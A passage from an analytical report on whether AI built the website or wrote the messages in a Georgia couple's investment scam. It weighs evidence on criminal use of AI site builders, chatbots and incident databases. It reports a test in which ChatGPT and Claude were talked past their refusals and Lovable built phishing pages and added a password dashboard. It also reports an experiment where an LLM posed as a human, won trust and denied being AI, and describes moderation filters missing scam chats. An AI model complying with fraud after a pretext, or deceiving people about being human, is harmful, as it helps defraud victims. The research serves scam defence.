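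The age of a website is harder to disguise. WHOIS, a public lookup service, shows when someone registered a domain, the name in a web address. Someone registered tickmilleas.com on about November 5, 2025, about nine days before agents reviewed the site. A broker that claims years of experience should have an older website, or at least a good explanation for a new one. The victim who met Luca in July had known him for about four months before that domain existed, which suggests that scammers can build trust first and choose the website later.

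An old domain is weaker evidence, because the original owner may have sold it. A new one isn't proof of fraud either, since honest businesses also register new domains. In Jerry's case, the police report recorded the address of Van Buren's company website, which included the name "Sophei". Anyone could have looked up the domain's registration date, but none of the press accounts gives it.

A small withdrawal is a much less reliable test, because scammers can pay it in the hope of a larger deposit. Even withdrawing the entire balance proves little if the victim then sends more money, as the victim who met Luca did.

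## Does building a scam website take AI?

Building a scam website does not take AI. Scammers ran fake trading platforms for years before AI could write a working website, and they can still buy one ready-made. But AI site builders were on the market by spring 2025, and criminals were already misusing them. The AI-generated "ghost site" that FOX 5 Atlanta reported is therefore possible, though it is much harder to tell whether it existed.

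### Platforms for sale

A trafficking survivor from a scam compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told Gressel and colleagues that a team leader had said these websites were very cheap and easy to get. A replica platform, with source code and versions for laptops, tablets and phones, supposedly sold for a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. This account is secondhand, and the survivor didn't know whether their own group had built its sites.

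The price is believable, because Le Touz and Wójcik found dozens of sellers offering similar goods. Website templates with hosting started at $50, and a complete package, including a mobile app and company registration in a tax haven, at about $2,500. The control panel they bought came with designs for cryptocurrency, foreign exchange and gold investments, in more than a dozen languages. They found its supplier's domain in hundreds of other scam sites.

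Throughout 2024, the security company Silent Push tracked a large network that ran relationship investment scams and phishing, which tricks people into entering passwords or card details on a fake page. The network's operators built phishing sites from a popular website template.

AI could still be involved elsewhere in the supply chain. A seller could use it to write a template, and the scammers who bought the template might never know. Product names are also unreliable evidence of AI use. Le Touz and Wójcik found a tool for managing social media accounts called "SCRM AI", but couldn't tell how much AI it contained.

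### What criminals have made with AI

Lovable is an AI site builder that also hosts the sites it builds. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* reports tens of thousands of malicious Lovable links in email every month from February 2025, the month before Jerry Dunaway heard from "Sophei Van Buren". Proofpoint, which sells email security, also saw Lovable links in text messages that promoted investment scams, but it doesn't say how many.

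In one campaign that June, scammers sent nearly 10,000 emails impersonating Aave, a cryptocurrency finance platform. The Lovable page only redirected visitors to another website, which asked them to connect their wallets and was probably designed to empty them. So a scam can involve an AI-generated site even if a person built the page that takes the money.

Okta, a login security company, found criminals using Vercel's AI site builder, v0, to copy the sign-in pages of several brands. De la Hoz (2025), in *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites*, writes that Okta's researchers could reproduce the result. They also found phishing sites on Vercel's hosting service that impersonated cryptocurrency companies. Axios' *Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds* (2025) reports that Okta had no evidence that the criminals had captured any passwords through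 the v0 sites.

Some criminals combine AI with templates. In June 2026 Google sued an alleged China-based network it calls the "Outsider Enterprise". According to Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026), Google alleges that the network rented out phishing software for as little as $88 a week, with more than 290 prebuilt templates that included imitations of brokerage firms. Customers who wanted something else could have an AI tool such as Google's Gemini write the code. Brittain's *Google targets AI-powered phishing in New York lawsuit* reports that the software came with step-by-step instructions for doing this.

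Counts of malicious links can make these operations look bigger than they are. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* connects the Outsider network to over 1 million fraudulent links but only 9,000 fake websites, more than 100 links per site. Google doesn't say how many of the sites used AI-written code. Proofpoint's monthly figures are also counts of links.

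Most of this evidence concerns phishing pages, which are simpler than fake trading platforms. A phishing page only has to look right for the minute or two it takes someone to type in a password, while a fake trading platform has to keep accounts, display changing balances and let the scammers manage their victims for months. There is less public evidence of criminals using AI to build such platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to support investment and romance scams, but the support may have been writing messages rather than building websites.

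### Do the tools refuse?

The best-known test is Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025), from a company that sells protection against online scams. In April 2025 its researchers posed as a "junior scammer" with no technical skill, using free accounts on ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable. They asked each tool to help with the same fraud, a text message leading to a fake Microsoft login page. They followed a script, which included a more innocent-sounding reason to give if a tool refused.

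The researchers awarded up to 380 points according to how far each tool complied and how useful its output would be to a scammer. They then converted the total to a ten-point scale and reversed it, so a high final score means strong resistance. The security company KELA reports the final scores in the last column.

| Tool | Help with the first request (out of 50) | Help with putting the page online (out of 20) | Overall resistance (out of 10) |
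|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 25 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude | 25 | 11 | 4.3 |
| Lovable | 50 | 19 | 1.8 |

ChatGPT and Claude both refused at first, then helped when the testers changed their story. Lovable built the page immediately. It initially declined to store stolen passwords but later did so, and it added an unrequested dashboard for viewing them. That dashboard is relevant to the Dunaways' case because a fake trading platform also needs a screen where its operators can track victims.

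The test covered a single scenario, and Guardio's own researchers judged the results. A copy of Microsoft's login page is also unusually easy to recognize as a fraud. AI tools would probably refuse less often to build a trading site under an invented name, since honest developers build trading sites too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts creating a website in a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

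Guardio had a commercial reason to publish alarming results. It has since become Lovable's partner and now scans every site made on the platform. But Proofpoint's researchers found much the same thing. They built working phishing sites on Lovable with one or two prompts and met no guardrails. Proofpoint also sells security products, so a test from someone who doesn't would be useful.

Lovable told Proofpoint that in July 2025 it introduced checks that run while a user describes a site, and daily scans of published projects. It also took down a group of hundreds of phishing domains within a week. Vercel restricted access to the sites Okta had found. It is less clear how well Lovable's new checks work. In November 2025, Google identified a phishing kit made with Lovable, though someone could have built it before July. De la Hoz points out that copies of v0 are publicly available, so criminals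 whom Vercel turns away could use those instead.

Guardio's scores are a poor guide to today's tools because AI companies have replaced their models since April 2025. But Guardio ran the test in the middle of the scam, so the scores are a better guide to the tools available to whoever deceived Jerry, and Lovable didn't add its new checks until a month after he called 911.

### Was this site AI-made?

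It is easy to slide from this evidence to a conclusion about the Dunaways:

1. AI can make a convincing scam website.
2. Scammers use AI to make some of their websites.
3. Therefore, AI made the site that deceived Jerry.

Nobody in the news coverage argues this explicitly, but a police officer, reporter or victim who saw a polished fake site could easily reason this way. The first two statements are true, though the evidence for both is stronger for phishing pages than for trading platforms. The third doesn't follow from them, because only some scam sites are made with AI and nothing in the argument suggests that this one was.

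We would need to know roughly what share of fake trading platforms AI had built by spring 2025 to conclude even that AI probably built this one. None of these investigations estimates that share. AI probably built the site if the share was 90%, but probably didn't if it was 10%.

The site's convincing appearance doesn't show that AI was used either, because platforms built without AI had been fooling victims for years. The police may have had better evidence, such as an examination of the site's code, but none of the coverage describes any. The phrase "AI-generated" is also vague, since it could mean that AI produced the whole platform, one page, or some of the text.

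### What would settle it

Investigators have connected other scams to AI tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitated a major cryptocurrency exchange. The researchers concluded that AI had "likely" sped up its construction. The code used a software component specific to the AI coding tool Lovable, and the pages loaded images from Lovable's servers. The kit was also more complex than a phishing page needs to be, and it contained long, conversational status messages typical of AI coding tools.

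The first two clues are the strongest, because they point to a particular product. Human programmers also write complicated code and wordy status messages, so the other two would be weak evidence by themselves.

The hosting company alone may not prove that a site was built with AI. When the security company Trend Micro looked for fake "prove you are human" pages, it found 52 on Vercel's hosting service, 43 on Lovable's and three on Netlify's. A Lovable address is good evidence of AI because the company's main product is an AI site builder, but Vercel and Netlify also host sites that people wrote themselves. A site without a Lovable address could still have been built with Lovable, since paying customers can use their own domains.

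Records from the scammers' side are more convincing because investigators don't have to infer AI use from the style of the code. Rapid7, another seller of security products, examined a server that a cryptocurrency fraudster had accidentally left open to the public (*Operation ASTERIX*, 2026). It contained project files and logs of the operator's sessions with AI coding assistants. An AI company's logs could be just as convincing if they tied an account and its requests to the site.

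The same methods can show that a site came from a template. Le Touz and Wójcik traced Lion Brokers, a fake platform in a US criminal case, to its supplier because the site loaded material from the supplier's domain. A similar match in Jerry's case would be strong evidence that the scammers did not generate the site themselves, although the supplier might still have used AI.

To run any of these checks, police would need the address of the page that displayed Jerry's balance and preferably a saved copy of it. They could then ask the hosting company who had opened the account and, if the code suggested that an AI builder had made the page, ask the builder's company for its records. The police report did record the address of Van Buren's company website, but that would help only if the false balance came from the same site or the same operators.

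### What AI would change

FBI special agent Daniel Polk said in WSB-TV's *‘A matter of when’* (2026), "AI did not invent the problem with fake websites; it just industrialized it." The report was mainly about fake online shops, which need a lot of victims because each may lose only the price of a shirt. A scam that takes $802,000 from one couple doesn't need as many victims, so AI may matter less to it.

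Cost is the clearest example. When Proofpoint wrote about Lovable, anyone could use it free for up to five prompts a day. That is cheaper than a $50 template, which matters to a beginner with no money or skills. But even the $2,500 package would be only about 0.3% of what the Dunaways reported losing, and it includes things a site builder doesn't provide, such as a registered company. Criminals without technical skills already had other help. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026) examined a dozen mature Chinese-language phishing services and found that they also make it easier for criminals to get started.

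There is good evidence that AI can copy websites quickly. Okta's researchers copied a login page in about 30 seconds, and the Outsider complaint alleges that customers could copy almost any website in minutes. This speed could help scammers replace a site after the authorities seize it, but they can also put their old files on a new domain, which takes little time and no AI. The replacement for tickmilleas.com, for example, was a near copy. AI would help more if scammers wanted every site to look different, because investigators often connect scam sites through shared templates. None of these investigations shows scammers using AI to vary the look of fake trading platforms.

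There is also evidence that AI improves scammers' language, but mostly in messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that bad grammar and awkward phrasing used to help people spot phishing, and that scammers can now remove these signs with LLMs. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts linked to scam networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used its models for tasks including translation. Websites had less room to improve, because a scammer who copies a real broker's site also copies its fluent English, and commercial templates already come in many languages.

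The evidence is weakest that scammers use AI to tailor a site to one victim. An AI builder could presumably make a trading page around a retiree's interests, or a company website to support a particular false identity. Van Buren's site had "Sophei" in its address, so someone had adapted at least the address to the character. But registering a name doesn't require AI, and none of these investigations describes an AI-built trading platform for a single person.

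## Can AI run the conversation?

AI can pose as a human friend in a text conversation for at least a week, and in an experiment by Gressel and colleagues it won more trust than human partners did. But in spring 2025, when Jerry Dunaway was exchanging messages with "Sophei Van Buren", scam workers were mostly using AI to help them write, and there is little evidence that it was running whole relationships by itself. Months of messages led Jerry to send the money, so AI could have mattered more in the messages than in building a website.

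### Who writes the messages

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group. They found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample of scam workers was not random.

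In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets and built their trust. The other 13% got victims to pay, laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else. The researchers drew this breakdown from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims, and staffing data that HR personnel confirmed. They apply the 87% to scam labor in general in their summary, but other compounds may divide the work differently.

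Much of the work was scripted. One Malaysian survivor said workers "just had to copy and paste", although they also learned how to give a target "emotional value". Another survivor played a successful woman in her 30s who worked in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men wouldn't ask much about it.

Once a victim trusted the worker, a senior colleague usually took over and handled the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described this kind of handover. A victim may therefore talk to several people using one name, which could explain why Van Buren is described both as a woman and as "he".

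The same arrangement makes the scam attractive to automate. Most of the staff do repetitive text work, which an LLM could do in many languages at once. A gang with fewer workers would also need less space, making it harder for police to find and raid.

### How workers used AI

The researchers started asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Their bosses had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Thirty of them reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which can hide a user's location.

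Workers routinely used AI to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies from the chat history. "It is all ChatGPT now," said one worker, who spoke no English. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls, so a victim who asked to see the new friend could be shown a convincing face.

Automation was much less common. Some groups used LLMs to vary their opening messages, and some were testing ways for one worker to chat with several victims at once. One insider described bots that sent greetings until the target replied, and then a person took over. No insider reported an LLM handling the whole trust-building stage.

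Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to an LLM. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as AI gets cheaper and police close more compounds. They call full automation inevitable, but the interviews can't establish that. They also expect people to keep handling the final stage, since insiders considered it too important to leave to software.

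### A week with two strangers

To test whether an LLM could build trust without a human operator, the researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks. Thirty-two people started the main experiment and 22 finished. The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant agreed to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes each per day for seven days. Participants didn't know that one partner was a person and the other was an LLM.

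The LLM partner mainly used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for summaries and as a backup. It waited before replying, made small typos and sometimes restarted a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners had invented backgrounds and followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks. On the fourth day, for example, the LLM's character had a fever, which gave the participant a reason to sympathize. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training.

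Afterward, participants rated statements about each partner on a five-point scale. The researchers compared each person's two ratings, which helps account for some people being more trusting than others.

| Measure | What the statements were about | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling more positive and less lonely after chatting | 0.020 |
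| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | The combined score | 0.007 |

The LLM scored higher on every measure. The p-value of 0.007 means that if people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about seven of every 1,000 experiments. It doesn't measure the size of the gap. By the usual cutoff of 0.05, the results for reliability and online trust are inconclusive, so the LLM's advantage is clearest in emotional warmth.

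On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's recommendation of a trading platform. The LLM persuaded 46% of participants, or about ten people, and the human partners persuaded 18%, or four.

One participant called the LLM "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive". Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some had moments of doubt, but simple excuses reassured them. One asked whether the partner was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

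### How strong is the result?

The installation result is weaker than the trust result. The researchers call the difference in installations significant but give no p-value for it. If ten people installed the LLM's app and four installed the human's, McNemar's exact test for paired yes-or-no answers gives a p-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people installed both. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's.

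The two partners also recommended different apps. The human suggested a puzzle app, while the LLM suggested a productivity app that its character claimed to have helped improve. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful, or wanted to do a friend a favor.

The human partners were also a fairly weak comparison. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scam workers have months of practice and that many are motivated by the threat of violence. The experiment therefore suggests that an LLM can outdo a briefly trained amateur, but not necessarily an experienced scammer.

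Participants also had a reason to trust both partners that Jerry didn't have, because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. The study required participants to keep talking to them, whereas most people can ignore an unexpected message from a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than investing life savings, so the 46% is not an estimate of how many people would send money. The experiment lasted a week, while Jerry's contact with Van Buren lasted about three months.

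Most participants had university degrees. The researchers argue that they were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, who may be easier to fool. That is plausible, but an experiment with only 22 participants is weak evidence about people in their seventies.

After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but participants may instead have noticed something odd earlier without understanding what it meant. Either way, choosing between two partners after learning that one is a machine is much easier than realizing, unprompted, that a new friend isn't human.

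As with Guardio's test, the models are out of date, so AI can probably do more now than the experiment showed. But both models were available when Van Buren was writing to Jerry.

### Why safety filters missed the conversations

The researchers also tested three tools that developers use to detect harmful text: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They had an LLM write 250 week-long conversations in which a scammer befriends a victim. None of the tools correctly identified any of the conversations.

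The tools flagged some of the conversations (18.8% for OpenAI's tool), but the researchers judged every flag to be a false alarm. In one case, a tool labeled the scammer's message "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment of the victim.

The tools failed because they are designed to detect things like threats, abuse and explicit crimes, and a scammer who is building trust writes none of these. A message telling someone to eat properly is harmless by itself. Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of invented tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a conversation develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of money.

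The invented conversations in the test covered only the first contact and the trust-building, so the test doesn't show whether the tools would have caught a later request for money. Real conversations may also differ from ones an LLM wrote.

Asking the new friend whether they are a bot may not help. The researchers instructed three leading models to play a human character, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No reply disclosed that it came from an AI. If Van Buren was a chatbot, Jerry could have asked and still received a false answer.

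### Persuading people to give money

The evidence is stronger that AI can persuade people to part with money, though only small amounts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people each had a text conversation with an AI or a human, without being told which.

In one experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

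This experiment involved real money, unlike the earlier one with the app. But the amount was only £1, the participants had just been given it, and the charity was genuine and well known. We can't tell from this result whether AI could talk someone into borrowing money for an investment.

The other experiments, on political opinions, suggest why AI did so well. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. This let it make many more factual claims. When the researchers restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

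An AI posing as a friend in a scam would need a similar restriction, because instant 300-word replies would look suspicious, and it would lose much of its advantage. The restricted AI still shifted opinions by about 10 percentage points, roughly twice as much as ordinary people did. Scam compounds don't generally employ champion debaters, so an AI writing at human speed might still be more persuasive than their average worker.

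Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which would suit a scammer who can make up profits and expert advice. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied only conversations between strangers, and an argument about government policy is quite different from a friendship. It is unclear whether AI would keep its advantage over a person after months of daily messages.

AI's influence on opinions also faded, from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This would matter less to scammers, who write every day and only need to keep the victim convinced until the next payment.

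### What AI companies have found

AI companies can sometimes see how scammers use their models. The case in their reports that comes closest to an automated relationship is in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A network probably based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered the men who clicked on the ads, then sent them to Telegram, where the scammers mixed automated messages with ones that workers wrote using ChatGPT.

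A human "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write messages pressing the men to pay for a series of "tasks". The handover resembles the one insiders described to Gressel and colleagues. But this wasn't an investment scam, and OpenAI published the case eight months after Jerry called 911. The company called the mix of a chatbot and manual prompting unusual.

OpenAI thinks this network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. But its main evidence was what the scammers typed into its models, and it couldn't verify their claims about victims or earnings.

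OpenAI first reported a case closer to Jerry's in February 2025, a month before Van Buren's first message. People running a relationship investment scam used ChatGPT to write replies to Facebook posts about golf. They often targeted American men in their 40s who worked in medicine. The case shows that scammers were already using an LLM to approach Americans about their interests, but not that the LLM carried on the conversations alone.

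OpenAI's July 2026 report on another Cambodian network describes workers using ChatGPT to write and translate messages on WhatsApp and Telegram. Some played romantic characters who later suggested cryptocurrency investments. One also used ChatGPT to make a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the screen was a working page or just a picture.

That investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp. Companies can therefore catch scammers by sharing information about suspicious accounts, even when filters don't flag the scammers' messages. The same network kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of its users discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. At least in this case, AI was helping to run an operation that seemed to use forced labor, and had not replaced the workers.

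Anthropic (2025) lists a case called "Romance scam bot powered by AI models", but the bot was less automated than that name suggests. It advised scammers, who talked to the victims themselves. According to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", and helped people write flattering messages to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea.

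These reports are a poor guide to how common each practice is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which mentions a network of fake dating apps, says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Companies also can't see what scammers do with models running on the scammers' own computers, so a fully automated scam could exist without appearing in any of their reports.

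The companies' observations mostly agree with the insiders' accounts. In October 2025 OpenAI said that the offenders it had banned were adding AI to their existing methods, not designing new ones around it. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse for the company, called the change "evolution, not revolution" in remarks reported by Scripps News, and added that evolution moves fast in AI.

### Was "Sophei Van Buren" an AI?

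Jerry's only hint that he was talking to an AI is his ambiguous remark to 11Alive, quoted by Moneywise, about swearing that "you're talking to a real person". Even if he meant that he had been talking to a machine, he said it after discovering the fraud and speaking to police, so he may have been drawing on what he had since learned or guessed rather than anything he noticed in the chat. How real Van Buren seemed doesn't show whether Jerry was talking to a person or an AI either, because both scam workers and the LLM in the seven-day experiment have passed as genuine friends.

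Rajiv Garg, the Emory professor, said, speaking generally, that scammers use AI to talk with many potential investors at once. The interviews with insiders partly support this, but this use of AI was still experimental in the compounds they described. His comment therefore makes AI involvement in the Georgia case only somewhat more plausible.

The claim about AI that FOX 5 Atlanta attributed to police was about the "ghost site", so it would not show who wrote the messages even if it were correct. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution and WSB-TV both describe the conversation without mentioning AI.

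If Van Buren's messages came from a compound like those described in the interviews, the person writing them probably used an LLM for at least some translation or editing. Every insider asked about AI in that period used ChatGPT at work. But no public evidence connects Van Buren to a compound, and a fluent English speaker would have needed less help.

An LLM is less likely to have run the whole relationship. The technology was probably good enough to try, but the insiders reported no case of it, and trafficked workers were cheaper. The scammers would also have had reason to assign a person to a victim who might invest hundreds of thousands of dollars.

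Jerry's WhatsApp history could help settle the question if he kept it. A message that included an LLM's refusal or a stray instruction would be strong evidence that AI was used, but a worker could have pasted it in by mistake. Long replies within a second or two would point more clearly to automation. Slow replies wouldn't rule it out, since the LLM in the experiment paused before answering and went offline at night.

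An AI company's records would be better evidence because they can help distinguish a worker asking for a draft from a program answering victims by itself. In the Indonesian case, OpenAI found both ordinary ChatGPT accounts and a customer using its API, which lets other software send requests to a model automatically. To find such records, investigators would first have to connect Van Buren's messages to an account with an AI company, perhaps by searching for the same text.

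## How the AI Incident Database and the FBI record AI fraud

The AI Incident Database collects public allegations that AI contributed to a harm, and the FBI counts complaints that mention AI. Neither requires proof that scammers used AI. Incident 1681 therefore adds no new evidence about what happened to the Dunaways, and the FBI's widely reported $893 million figure does not measure how much money AI helped criminals steal in 2025.

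### What the database accepts

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Its founders took the idea from aviation, where investigators record accidents so that engineers can avoid repeating them. Anyone can submit a report, and on the database's *About* page the nonprofit asks people to do so even if they doubt that an event qualifies. Two editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, decide what to do with the submissions. The page lists 902 new incidents from Atherton and 156 from anonymous contributors, the next largest source. Atherton is also the only editor named on Incident 1681, so the collection depends heavily on one person's judgment.

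The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted over 750 incidents, and the database's incident numbers had passed 1,680 by September 2026.

The AI Incident Database defines an AI incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". "Alleged" means that someone has publicly claimed it happened. "Implicated" means that AI played an important part in the chain of events, though it need not be the main cause. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says that the database does not independently decide whether each claim is true.

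The guide does require at least one source that supports the essential facts and establishes that AI was involved, even if nobody knows which model. Evidence of AI involvement can be a named product, an admission, a technical description or a "credible attribution". Editors should also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. When a claim rests on a press report or a pending lawsuit, they add a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", which they can drop once a court or regulator has formally found a violation.

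Atherton and McGregor published this version of the guide on October 1, 2026, about three weeks after Incident 1681 appeared. The guide mostly describes existing practice, but Atherton may have been following earlier wording when he wrote the entry.

### Incident 1681 under those rules

The entry's title uses two of these qualifiers, "reportedly" for the loss and "purported" for the AI-generated ghost site. In the description, police "reportedly told the couple" about the site. This wording presents the claim as secondhand, consistent with what FOX 5 Atlanta disclosed about its sources.

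The entry contains no product name, admission or technical description, so it probably qualifies because of a credible attribution. An editor could reasonably treat the police as credible, even without a named officer or published evidence.

The entry is weaker on the question of what would have happened without AI. Even if the police were right that AI generated the site, the scammers could instead have bought a $50 template that displayed the same false balance, and the couple would probably have lost their money in much the same way. On a strict reading, Incident 1681 might therefore not qualify.

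A looser reading would include the Georgia scam. The guide counts a scam as an incident when criminals use deceptive AI-generated material against a target, and a fake account page would qualify. But this reading would also include almost any scam in which someone used AI, including one where a worker used ChatGPT to correct the grammar.

Three news reports support the entry: FOX 5's, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's, and a 2026 CBS News report titled "AI scams in Georgia and South Florida: How scammers use deepfakes to steal millions". The AI Incident Database displays the opening lines of the CBS report, which are about fake voices, photos and phone calls rather than websites. Neither of the other two reports describes a deepfake (AI-made video or audio that imitates a real person). The editor's note names only FOX 5 as relaying the claim about an AI-generated site and describes the other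 outlets' accounts as "broader". CBS therefore doesn't appear to be a second source for that claim.

The entry omits WSB-TV's report, the only one to mention malware. According to the editor's note, the technical explanation varies between sources, but someone who read only the three attached reports could miss the possibility of malware. Under the guide, editors should add reports that offer a substantially different perspective, and WSB-TV's would be a good candidate.

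The entry also lists WhatsApp under "alleged implicated AI systems", alongside fake investment platforms, cryptocurrency trading platforms and generative AI systems. Atherton and McGregor call this field "Implicated Systems" and use it for both technical and nontechnical systems, including a messaging service that merely carried a deceptive campaign. The listing is therefore almost certainly not an allegation that WhatsApp's own AI took part in the scam. The public page's label is misleading because it describes everything in the field as AI.

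The developer field contains "Generative AI developers", a placeholder which, according to the guide, is only for cases where the company is unknown but the type of technology is established. In this case, the type of technology is in doubt. The page has "Alleged" in front of the field, but a researcher who downloads the data and counts incidents involving generative AI will count this one the same as a proven case.

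### The 15-month gap

The entry has an incident date of June 12, 2025, but Atherton created it on September 8, 2026, almost 15 months later. Its AI claim is the one FOX 5 reported in 2025, and nothing in the entry suggests that police found anything new in the meantime.

The editor's notes don't explain the delay. The most likely reason is that the CBS report, the only one of the three reports from 2026, brought an old local story to the editor's attention. A backlog could also have contributed, since the database has two incident editors and its *About* page lists outside groups that have collected large numbers of incidents still waiting for entry. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an event and its discovery can be months or years apart, so a long gap is not unusual.

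### Cases with firmer proof

Some other AI fraud cases have much better evidence. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced a Florida man for a scheme in which he used AI-cloning software to impersonate a popular online streamer. *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) reports that he tricked the creators of a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or internet trend, into paying about $260,000 for a fake endorsement. The court record identifies who used the AI and what he used it for. AI's contribution is also clearer than in the Dunaways' case, because the victims were paying for an endorsement from the streamer it imitated.

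The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate incident monitor that includes another Georgia case. *AI-Driven Catfishing Scam Leads to Financial and Property Loss in Georgia* (2026) describes a man who allegedly used AI, voice-altering tools and stolen photos to pose as a woman he had invented. A victim who thought he was engaged to her lost money and his vehicle, and police arrested the suspect for identity fraud. An arrest is weaker evidence than a conviction, but it gives investigators a suspect and possibly his devices.

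A fake recording of a famous person is also easier to check than a website, because the person can deny making it. An 86-year-old woman in Ontario lost $900,000 after seeing a deepfake of Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney on Facebook, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026). She lost about as much as the Dunaways, also through a fraudulent investment platform. But the AI claim in her case is about the advertisement that drew her in, not the platform.

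Software wrote both of the OECD's summaries, and they state the AI claims as fact, without an "allegedly" even for the man who had only been arrested. The AI Incident Database's wording is better. Its *Incident 1306* refers to an "alleged" AI-generated impersonation of Elon Musk that reportedly cost a Florida couple $45,000. In ClickOrlando's (2025) coverage of the case, a security specialist explained that a deepfake may move only the face while the neck and body stay still. This is a general sign of deepfakes, not a finding about the material that fooled the couple. Incident 1306's claim is therefore easier to test than Incident 1681's, but it has not necessarily been proven.

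### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints to IC3, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. It counted 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, or about 71%.

| Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Total | AI-related | AI-related share |
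|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| All losses | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud complaints | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Complaints by people 60 and over | 201,266 | 3,143 | 1.6% |
| Losses of people 60 and over | $7.75 billion | $352 million | 4.5% |

People aged 60 and over filed about 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses. Their average AI-related loss was about $112,000, compared with $40,000 for all ages. They were less likely than complainants overall to mention AI. Criminals may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to notice it or think to report it.

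Investment fraud complaints that mention AI also involve larger losses, averaging about $145,000 compared with $118,500 for all investment fraud. AI may make these scams more effective, but the difference could also arise because people who lose more money write more detailed complaints or spend longer finding out how the scam worked, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

The totals are inexact. The AI-related complaints that the FBI sorts by type of crime add up to only 13,496, which leaves about 8,900 complaints and $95 million in losses unsorted, some of which could be investment fraud. The report's chapter on AI also lists 7,623 complaints that involve both AI and cryptocurrency, while its chapter on cryptocurrency lists 8,712, and the losses differ by $83 million. The FBI doesn't explain the difference, although its appendix warns that the statistics can change as investigations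 proceed.

### What "AI-related" means

The appendix defines an AI-related complaint as one in which the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data such as the type of crime. The report doesn't describe any check on whether the criminals used AI, and checking more than 22,000 complaints would be very difficult.

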